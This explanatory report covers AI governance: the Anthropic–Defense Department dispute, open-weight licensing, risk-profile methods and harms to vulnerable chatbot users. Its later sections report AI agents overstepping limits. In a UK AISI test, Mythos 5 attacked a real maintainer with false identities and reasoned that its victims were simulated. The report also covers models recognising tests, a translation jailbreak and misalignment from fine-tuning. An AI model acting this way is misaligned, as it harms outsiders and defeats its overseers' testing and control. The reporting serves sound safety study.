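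The two positions are compatible because the contract ties the limits to existing rules. It forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause has no effect where no rule requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes the laws and policies as they stand today. The published extract gives a date for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, but it contains no general statement that later changes won't apply.

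On 2 March the parties tightened the limits on surveillance. The contract now forbids the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals," including tracking them through data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use the system.

OpenAI relies more on technical control than Anthropic did. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safeguards around them, can update its classifiers, and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that these measures make its limits easier to enforce than a usage policy, and the court's description of Claude Gov supports the comparison. Amodei told his employees that these safeguards were "safety theater". The Intercept (2026) objected that the public has no proof that the limits hold. The objection is fair, since outsiders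 cannot inspect a classified deployment.

OpenAI has since published principles for all its national security work. They allow AI to help select military targets, subject to closer review, and do not require a person to approve each action a weapon takes. People must instead make informed decisions about conditions such as the type of target, the area and the length of time. These rules may be less strict than the short version of OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons suggests.

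### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two laws. The older law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Challenges to exclusions under that law go to ordinary district courts, and Anthropic filed one in California. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under it.

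The California court suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The court also found no evidence for his warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot access, alter or shut it down, and the Department tests every new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

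The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The majority, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Department could not keep using systems "trapped in amber".

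The majority also disagreed with the California court about the government's motive, holding that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" required deception and subversion, and that the law therefore does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

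The majority's reading is hard to limit to Anthropic. OpenAI runs its own safeguards around the models it supplies and can change those safeguards while the Department is using the models. That gives OpenAI more power to deny a function than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, so it would seem to meet this part of the definition too. Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

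On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

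At the start of December 2026 the exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force, although Anthropic had won its case against the other designation. A reversal may come too late to restore Anthropic's business with the Department. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

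### Who should set the limits?

Neither court decided whether a developer ought to refuse a lawful government use. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare rests on a technical judgment about reliability. Anthropic trained the model and knows a good deal about how it fails, so the company has reason not to sell it for a job where errors kill people. Its ban on mass surveillance rests on a judgment about the law. An agency might lawfully buy records of people's movements, and an AI system could turn them into profiles of millions of citizens before any legislature had considered the practice. If a developer allowed this use until a new statute passed, it would meanwhile be helping with surveillance that the statute might forbid.

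Critics reply that armed forces cannot plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful operations. Thayer (2026) argues this for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. The objection is stronger against the surveillance ban than against the weapons ban. Anthropic presented the weapons ban as a limit of current models and could lift it if tests showed that models had become reliable, but training a language model gives a company no special authority on how much privacy citizens are owed.

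But Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, so the disagreement is about selling with conditions. Anthropic stated its conditions in advance and offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and the Department was free to decline them. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Michael's best evidence of something closer to a veto was his account of a December 2025 meeting, where he said Anthropic's leaders told him that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on that call, but this is a reason to choose another supplier rather than to penalise Anthropic.

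The case for leaving such limits to elected authorities is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Someone who welcomes Anthropic's two bans might be alarmed if another company used the same power to withhold its model from an agency investigating that company. OpenAI argues in its principles that "accountable democratic institutions" should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors".

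The trouble with this argument is that a use can be lawful without elected representatives having approved it, sometimes only because nobody has yet prohibited it. Hegseth, not Congress, wrote the "any lawful use" term, and his Department also writes some of the policies that determine which uses are allowed. When a use is secret, courts and voters may never learn of it. Accountability is a good reason for Congress to set limits on military AI, but a much weaker reason for a supplier to drop its own limits before Congress has acted. OpenAI hasn't fully accepted the argument either, since its principles list both lawful and unlawful uses that it will not support for any government.

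### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still restrict its use by contract, but loses most other means of control. Users can train away the model's refusals and run it without any blocking system, and the developer cannot see what they do or suspend their accounts.

Meta's licence for Llama includes a usage policy that bans military and espionage uses, among others. If users break the terms, Meta can end the licence, and they must then delete the model. Chinese researchers, some from institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, nevertheless adapted an early Llama model into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. When Reuters reported on it in November 2024, Meta said that any such use was unauthorised. A few days later Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. The American contractors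 had needed this permission because, unlike ChatBIT's developers, they obey licences.

A licence influences people and companies that have something to lose. A large company usually has lawyers read the terms before it builds a product on a model, and a cloud provider that hosts the model can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms. The licence also gives the developer grounds to sue a violator it can identify and reach. It has little effect on anonymous users or hostile states, who account for much of the severe risk.

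OpenAI released its gpt-oss open models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses, and added a short policy asking users to comply with the law. With these terms, OpenAI gives up some influence over companies that respect licences, but avoids setting bans it cannot enforce.

Claude Gov resembled an open model in some ways, since Anthropic could neither monitor the Department's use nor switch the model off. But Anthropic could negotiate over its two bans, because it knew who its customer was and the customer would want the next version. A developer that publishes each new version for anyone to download lacks this bargaining power.

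## How a risk profile is built for a model and its conditions of use

Once a developer has written its rules, it has to estimate how much harm the model could still do, both when people follow the rules and when they break them. It records the estimate in the model's risk profile.

Risk profiles use five terms from safety engineering. A hazard is anything that could cause harm. For a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a customer, one hazard might be a tendency to occasionally run commands that delete data it should have kept. Exposure means the people and things a hazard can reach, such as the firms that have connected the agent to live data. Vulnerability is how easily and how badly the hazard can hurt them, so a firm without backups is more vulnerable than one that backs up its data every night. Likelihood is the chance that an exposed firm comes to harm within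 a stated period, and severity is how bad that harm is. The same terms apply to people, and some, such as minors and users in distress, may be more vulnerable than others.

International standards disagree on what risk is. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, the general standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes pleasant surprises. The product-safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people, and they prefer this definition for frontier AI. Adding the number of people exposed gives a simple formula for each combination of use, group of users and condition:

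expected harm = number exposed × chance of harm × severity

If 50,000 firms connect the coding agent to live data for a year, each firm has a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing data, and each loss wastes 40 hours of work, the total expected harm is 400 hours. If the agent had to ask before every deletion, the chance might fall to 1 in 50,000 and the expected harm to 40 hours. The formula has no separate term for vulnerability because vulnerability affects both the chance and the severity of a loss. Backups reduce the severity, and an employee who checks the agent's commands reduces the chance.

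If a developer calculated this figure for every combination and added up the results, the total would hide rare disasters. Suppose one product gives each of 1,000 people a separate 1 in 100 chance of dying each year, and another has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 1,000 people at once. Both cause ten expected deaths a year. The first product's maker would see about ten deaths every year and could look for the cause, while the second's would probably see none for decades and might conclude that the product was safe.

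An estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Combining it with well-measured everyday harms produces a total that looks more precise than it is. For similar reasons, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends separate responses to different kinds of harm. It prioritizes prompt containment for frequent harms that spread quickly. For widespread harms that are hard to reverse, it recommends tests before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and a way to roll the system back or shut it down.

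### Working backwards from a catastrophe

Under Meta's framework for severe risks, its staff and outside experts start with a catastrophic outcome, such as fraud so extensive that it causes large financial losses or mass casualties. They then work back to tests of whether a model could contribute to that outcome, rather than adding up expected harms.

The experts write at least one threat scenario for each outcome. In the fraud scenario, criminals use AI to choose victims, win their trust over long conversations and move the money, at much lower cost than they could without frontier AI. The experts then identify the enabling capabilities, which are what a model must be able to do for the scenario to work. For fraud, these include running tens of thousands of believable accounts and moving funds past controls on money laundering.

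Finally, Meta tests for those capabilities, adding harder tests as the model improves. Once a model reaches a certain level in cybersecurity or biology, for example, Meta brings in red-teamers, who try to get harmful results from it. Testers give the model the tools it would have in the planned deployment, because a model with a code editor and a web browser can do more than the same model in a chat window.

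Meta includes an outcome only if it meets all four of these criteria. The examples of what each would exclude are invented.

| Criterion | What the outcome must satisfy | What it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Experts can trace a path to it and simulate at least one scenario along the way | A disaster that nobody can describe in steps |
| Catastrophic | The harm is large, devastating and potentially irreversible | One patient following wrong medical advice |
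| Net new | Nobody could bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with those skills without general-purpose AI | Phishing at the scale criminals already manage |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the effects at once, or have no feasible way to repair them | A slow decline in pupils' writing |

The "net new" criterion compares what is possible with AI to what would be possible in a world without general-purpose AI. A developer therefore can't drop an outcome from the list on the grounds that a competitor already sells an equally capable model. An existing type of crime also counts if AI makes it possible on a new scale or at a lower cost.

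The plausibility criterion is harder to defend because, although it keeps the method practical, it excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate, however severe. Meta partly makes up for this by listing further outcomes that it needs more research to measure, and it concedes that it may not have anticipated every scenario.

For loss of control, Meta treats the failure of a control as the outcome rather than trying to list the eventual harms, many of which may be impossible to foresee. One such failure would be losing the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, which could happen if the model's behaviour in tests consistently failed to predict its behaviour in use. A model's ability to tell when it is being tested is one of the capabilities that enable this scenario.

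Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario and do not include a probability. Meta therefore does not have to guess how many criminals will try to carry it out, but two models can get the same rating even if one will reach a hundred times as many people.

### Starting from the context

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In the Map function, an organisation describes the setting of an AI system before anyone measures its risks. According to a summary by Ziosi and colleagues, the organisation has to specify why it is developing the system, the system's features and requirements, who the stakeholders are, and which aspects of the setting will matter.

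Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters. Under Map, its staff would record:

1. the purpose of the letters, the doctors who check them, the patients who read them, and the laws on medical records;
2. the task the model performs and the known limits of its knowledge;
3. the expected benefits and costs, compared with letters that doctors write themselves;
4. the risks from parts that other companies supply, including the model itself;
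5. the likely effects on patients and staff, with the likelihood and size of each.

The hospital should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

Map would identify the risk of a letter giving a patient the wrong dose, whereas Meta's method would not, because harm to one patient is not a catastrophe. But a developer cannot map every hospital, law firm and school that might use its model. NIST partly addresses this by publishing profiles for particular sectors or uses, which organisations can adapt.

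Dividing the work makes sense because the developer can test for catastrophic capabilities, which a hospital has neither the expertise nor the access to assess, and the hospital can study its own patients and procedures. Both may still miss some harms. If a model gives slightly worse advice to people who write in a certain dialect, each hospital may see too few cases to notice, and the developer may not consider the harm severe enough to look for.

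### How conditions change the estimate

Tools and internet access affect exposure most directly. An agent with tools can affect other people's systems itself, whereas a model that can only write text needs a person to act on its output. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, which allowed it to reach systems outside the test.

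These incidents also show how much an estimate of likelihood depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which puts the rate at about one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to review them more closely. A developer estimating the risk for online agents should leave out sessions that were offline.

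Even a very low incident rate matters if enough people use a model. At one incident in 120 million sessions, a service with a billion sessions a day would have about eight incidents daily. Doubling the number of sessions would double the expected harm even if nobody changed the model.

The length of a session affects what a model can accomplish. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, called "The Last Ones". According to The Decoder, older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber improved steeply after processing more than a million tokens. In their best attempts, they completed all 32 steps. A test that stopped before a million tokens would have missed much of what the newer models could do.

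A model's safeguards can be weaker in some languages because it may understand requests in a language but have had little safety training in it. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and got past GPT-4's refusals for 79% of them, compared with about 1% in English. Current models may do better, but a developer can't infer that from tests in English.

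Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can change the model more than its user expects. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

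Meta's framework presumes that a model with minor fine-tuning or new tools keeps the original's rating, and it requires safeguards at least equivalent to the original's. Meta publishes a new assessment if the changes materially increase the model's dangerous capabilities. The GPT-4o experiment suggests that this condition is too narrow on its own, since fine-tuning made the model behave worse without making it more capable. Meta also promises to update a report whenever a change in circumstances materially alters its assessment, which could cover such a case if Meta noticed it.

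Developers and testers need results with safeguards both on and off. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI turned off the model's cyber classifiers to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. The result describes the hazard, but to estimate the harm from a release, the developer also has to know how often the classifiers would stop such an attempt.

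### The July 2026 incident at UK AISI

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It kept the agents isolated from its own systems, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits.

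In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, and UK AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The conduct began on 25 July, and on 28 July UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

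Internet access let the agents reach people outside the test, and those people's caution limited the damage. UK AISI acknowledged that in several cases worse damage was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

The models behaved very differently under these conditions. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined, but that is an average of only about nine runs each, too few to rule out such behaviour. Still, the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the model mattered as well as the conditions.

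Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious case without internet access. In long sessions, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue with simulated responses from its tools.

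After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when the team asked it separately, that an attack would cause harm and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every run the team observed, even with all 16 edits. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. The direct prohibition therefore had a large effect on whether the model continued the attack, while evidence about the victim had none. An operator would normally put such a prohibition in the instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

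A developer who had only asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable would have received a reassuring answer and built a badly wrong risk profile from it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model used a kind of motivated reasoning, because its invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it treated a file written for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers consider their evidence about the cause indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model.

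The team also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios, again with classifiers off, and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
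| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack more often where attacks are easier. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

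Some models also suspected that the scenarios weren't real, which could bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks its victims are simulated may attack more freely. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses from its tools were fabricated. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead behave better than usual. Anthropic's newer models raised the possibility of a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 was due to better conduct.

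UK AISI stressed that the general public cannot get models with this combination of settings, but some customers can come closer to it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited users for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into the publicly available Fable 5. An invited user who let an agent run for days with open internet access would recreate much of the test. The 9 in 43 figure can't be applied directly to those users, because their tasks and instructions differ from the test's, but it is more relevant to them than to Fable 5's users.

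UK AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. By 1 October 2026, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, and it was resuming most of the paused tests.

### The developer's own staff as first users

UK AISI's incident happened before any customer was involved. Much of a model's early use does too, because developers usually give a new model to their own employees for weeks or months before releasing it. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its public announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

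A developer's employees are few, but they may use a model under risky conditions. An AI agent may work for hours on the company's most valuable code, and a dishonest employee may try to misuse or steal the model. Meta considers cyber and biological disasters more likely to come from outsiders who misuse a released model, but thinks loss of control could be about as likely in internal use as in any other deployment.

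Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview shows why better behaviour does not always mean less risk. The company judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, the one that most reliably acted as intended. But the model was more capable than earlier ones, including at getting around restrictions, and people used it more autonomously. If a model makes half as many dangerous mistakes per task but employees give it four times as many tasks, the expected number of dangerous mistakes doubles.

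Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's conduct before allowing wider internal use of the model as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. Anthropic accepted that long sessions on a network were hard to test thoroughly in a short time. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on gradual deployment and live monitoring than on testing beforehand. The case supports this, though monitoring catches some harmful actions only after they have taken effect.

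California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require leading developers to plan for and report on risks from internal use of their models, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. They propose that a company write a new report, including an argument that this is safe, whenever it gives its staff a substantially more capable or riskier model. They would keep most details about insider threats confidential and share them only with regulators.

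### One model in four contexts

This example combines these parts into a risk profile for an invented model, Larch. Larch is good at programming, and the harm considered is damage to computer systems, measured in hours of repair work. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Context | Exposed | Yearly chance of ordinary harm | Hours lost each time | Expected hours lost per year | Yearly chance of a disaster |
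|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat app, no tools | 20 million people | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Coding agent for customers, safeguards on | 500,000 firms | 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Verified security testers, open internet, classifiers off | 2,000 firms | 1 in 100 | 500 | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Developer's own staff, long unattended sessions | 300 internal systems | 1 in 10 | 50 | 1,500 | 1 in 1,000 |

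The chat app reaches by far the most people, but its expected harm is low because Larch can't act on anyone's system there. The coding agent has the highest expected harm. If customers started letting it run unattended overnight and the chance of harm tripled, the expected loss would rise to 60,000 hours with no change to the model. For the security testers, the developer could replace open internet access with a list of approved systems. If this cut the number of exposed firms to 200, the expected loss from ordinary harm would fall to 1,000 hours.

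Staff use has the lowest expected loss when disasters are left out, but a disaster is 100 times as likely there as with the coding agent. Suppose a disaster would mean 5 million lost hours. Including it would add 5,000 expected hours to the staff total, bringing it to 6,500, still well below the coding agent's 20,050. A developer who went by these totals would therefore work on the coding agent first.

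The ranking also depends on the chance of a disaster, which is the number the developer knows least about. If that chance were 1 in 100 for staff use instead of 1 in 1,000, the staff total would rise to 51,500 hours, the highest of the four. With no past disasters to learn from, the developer would struggle to tell which figure was right. It could still monitor Larch's long sessions and limit which internal systems Larch can reach, since both measures would be worthwhile under either estimate.

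## How risk differs between groups of users

The risk profile for Larch put 20 million chat users in one row and gave each of them the same chance of harm. The actual risk varies widely between users. A reply that would barely affect most adults could seriously harm a child or someone in a mental health crisis, and a reply cautious enough for them may be useless to a nurse.

### What an average score hides

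Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's users are suicidal, and it responds badly to half of them but safely to everyone else. It treats 99.925% of its users safely, but if it has 800 million users, it is failing 600,000 people in danger. Fixing the problem completely would raise the overall safety rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who tracked only that rate might not notice the problem or the fix.

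An average can also mislead when it measures responses instead of users. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots had held sexually explicit conversations with accounts registered to minors. A Meta spokesman replied that sexual content made up less than 0.02% of what under-18s received from the chatbots over 30 days, according to Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025). At that rate, almost 2,000 out of 10 million responses could be sexual. The percentage would be the same whether 2,000 teenagers saw one each or 20 teenagers saw 100 each, though the second case would be much more worrying for those 20.

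Scoring each group separately would help, but a developer would have to know who belongs to which group. People rarely disclose when they sign up that they are ill or 12 years old.

### Harm to users and harm by users

A model can endanger some of its users, such as children and people in crisis, while other users, such as fraudsters, can use it to endanger other people. Frameworks for severe risks, like Meta's, deal mostly with users who endanger others, and the habits developers learn from that work can be wrong for protecting users who are in danger.

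When a fraudster asks for a phishing script, a refusal is usually enough, but a bare refusal leaves someone who writes that they want to die alone with the problem. A person in distress may also state the purpose of their request openly, while a fraudster has a reason to hide it. Adults may take some risks with their own health or money, so a warning can be enough when someone asks about a very strict diet, but a fraudster can't consent to a financial loss on the victim's behalf.

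One conversation can involve both kinds of risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) describes claims that chatbots from Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, contributed to several teenagers' suicides and encouraged others towards violence against their families.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of its users showed signs of three serious problems in a given week (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The numbers of people are those shares multiplied by the more than 800 million weekly users that TechBriefly (2025) reported at the time.

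| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people a week. For suicide, the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, which the share of users leaves out. Consumers were sending 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 0.05% of those would be about 1.3 million.

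To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation and what a good or bad response would be. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides, and a detection system flagged the conversations that seemed to match. Emotional attachment counted only if it appeared to harm the user's relationships or wellbeing, or to interfere with their obligations.

Rare conditions are hard to count this way, as OpenAI acknowledges. If 700 out of a million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that was right about 99% of people with signs and 99% of people without them would flag 693 of the 700, along with nearly 10,000 people who showed no signs. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, but it gives no error rates for its detectors, so outsiders can't tell how far off its estimates might be. The estimates could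 also be too low, because some people in crisis don't show it in what they type.

The figures are based on signs, not diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal, and some of them may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is awake. A weekly figure also understates how many people are affected over a year, unless the same people appear every week.

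OpenAI also reported that, after an update to GPT-5, responses that fell short of its guidelines became about 65% less common in real conversations about suicide and psychosis, and about 80% less common where users showed emotional reliance. It did not publish the starting rate, so readers cannot tell how many bad responses remain. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI built such tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

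The standard itself is open to dispute, since clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests six months after withdrawing an overly flattering GPT-4o update.

By September 2026 OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). At the 2025 rate, 1.5 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. That rate may no longer hold, because both the users and the model have changed. OpenAI also warned that its later measurements might not be comparable.

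### Character.AI and the lawsuits over teenagers

Developers have changed their products most for minors, and lawsuits were a major reason. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and its financial backer, Google, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She argued that the company's chatbots had groomed and sexually abused him and caused his death. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, notes that Character.AI had claimed its platform was safe for users aged 13 and up.

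Soon after Garcia sued, Harrison Dupré's publication, Futurism, found many characters on the platform devoted to suicide. Their creators often described them as offering "suicide prevention" or mental health support, but in conversation the characters romanticised suicide, and one discouraged a reporter from calling a crisis line. Anyone could create a character and write its description, so users could tell very little from the description about how the character would behave.

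Legal and regulatory pressure on chatbot companies grew during 2025. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the effects of AI companions on children and teenagers (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*). In October, California passed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

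Character.AI then went further than any of these rules required. On 29 October it announced that from 25 November it would no longer let under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, though they could still make videos and stories with them. Until then, it would limit these conversations to two hours a day and then lower the limit (Fortune, 2025). This gave teenagers a few weeks to adjust, which matters for those who may have grown attached to a character.

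In its announcement, quoted in Futurism's *Scratch That*, Character.AI said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the danger is that teenagers become attached to the chatbot, a filter for sexual or violent content will not remove it, and excluding teenagers from open-ended chat makes more sense than improving the filter. But Character.AI cited no internal research showing that attachment is the danger, and it did not mention the lawsuits.

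Excluding teenagers also works only if the company can recognise them. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would check ages. A teenager who gets past the check, or moves to another companion app, is no safer than before.

In October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's statement, blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says the platform will close if no suitable buyer comes forward. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) links the filing to the families' lawsuits. The bankruptcy is poor evidence about the exclusion because the company had lost some of its users and was facing expensive litigation at the same time.

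### Guessing who is under 18

OpenAI chose to allow teenagers on ChatGPT but give them different rules. In January 2026 it began rolling out a system that predicts whether each account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI's policy is to apply the teenage rules.

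An adult whom the system classifies as a minor keeps the account but loses access to some material, such as romantic role play. To regain access, the adult sends a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Some adults still resent the process, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that many of them objected less to the extra step than to giving more personal information because software had misclassified them.

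The opposite error exposes a minor to the adult version. The system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate 12 million of them would be treated as adults. OpenAI could catch more of them by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would then also flag more adults. Wrongly flagging 2% of 700 million adults would inconvenience 14 million people.

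The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on what the adult version contains. OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" with erotic text chats, which would have made every such error more serious. Its advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, partly because they expected minors to get around the age checks. In March 2026 the company put the plan on hold indefinitely, as The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported. A developer that loosens its rules for adults therefore needs better age checks than one that applies the same cautious rules to everyone.

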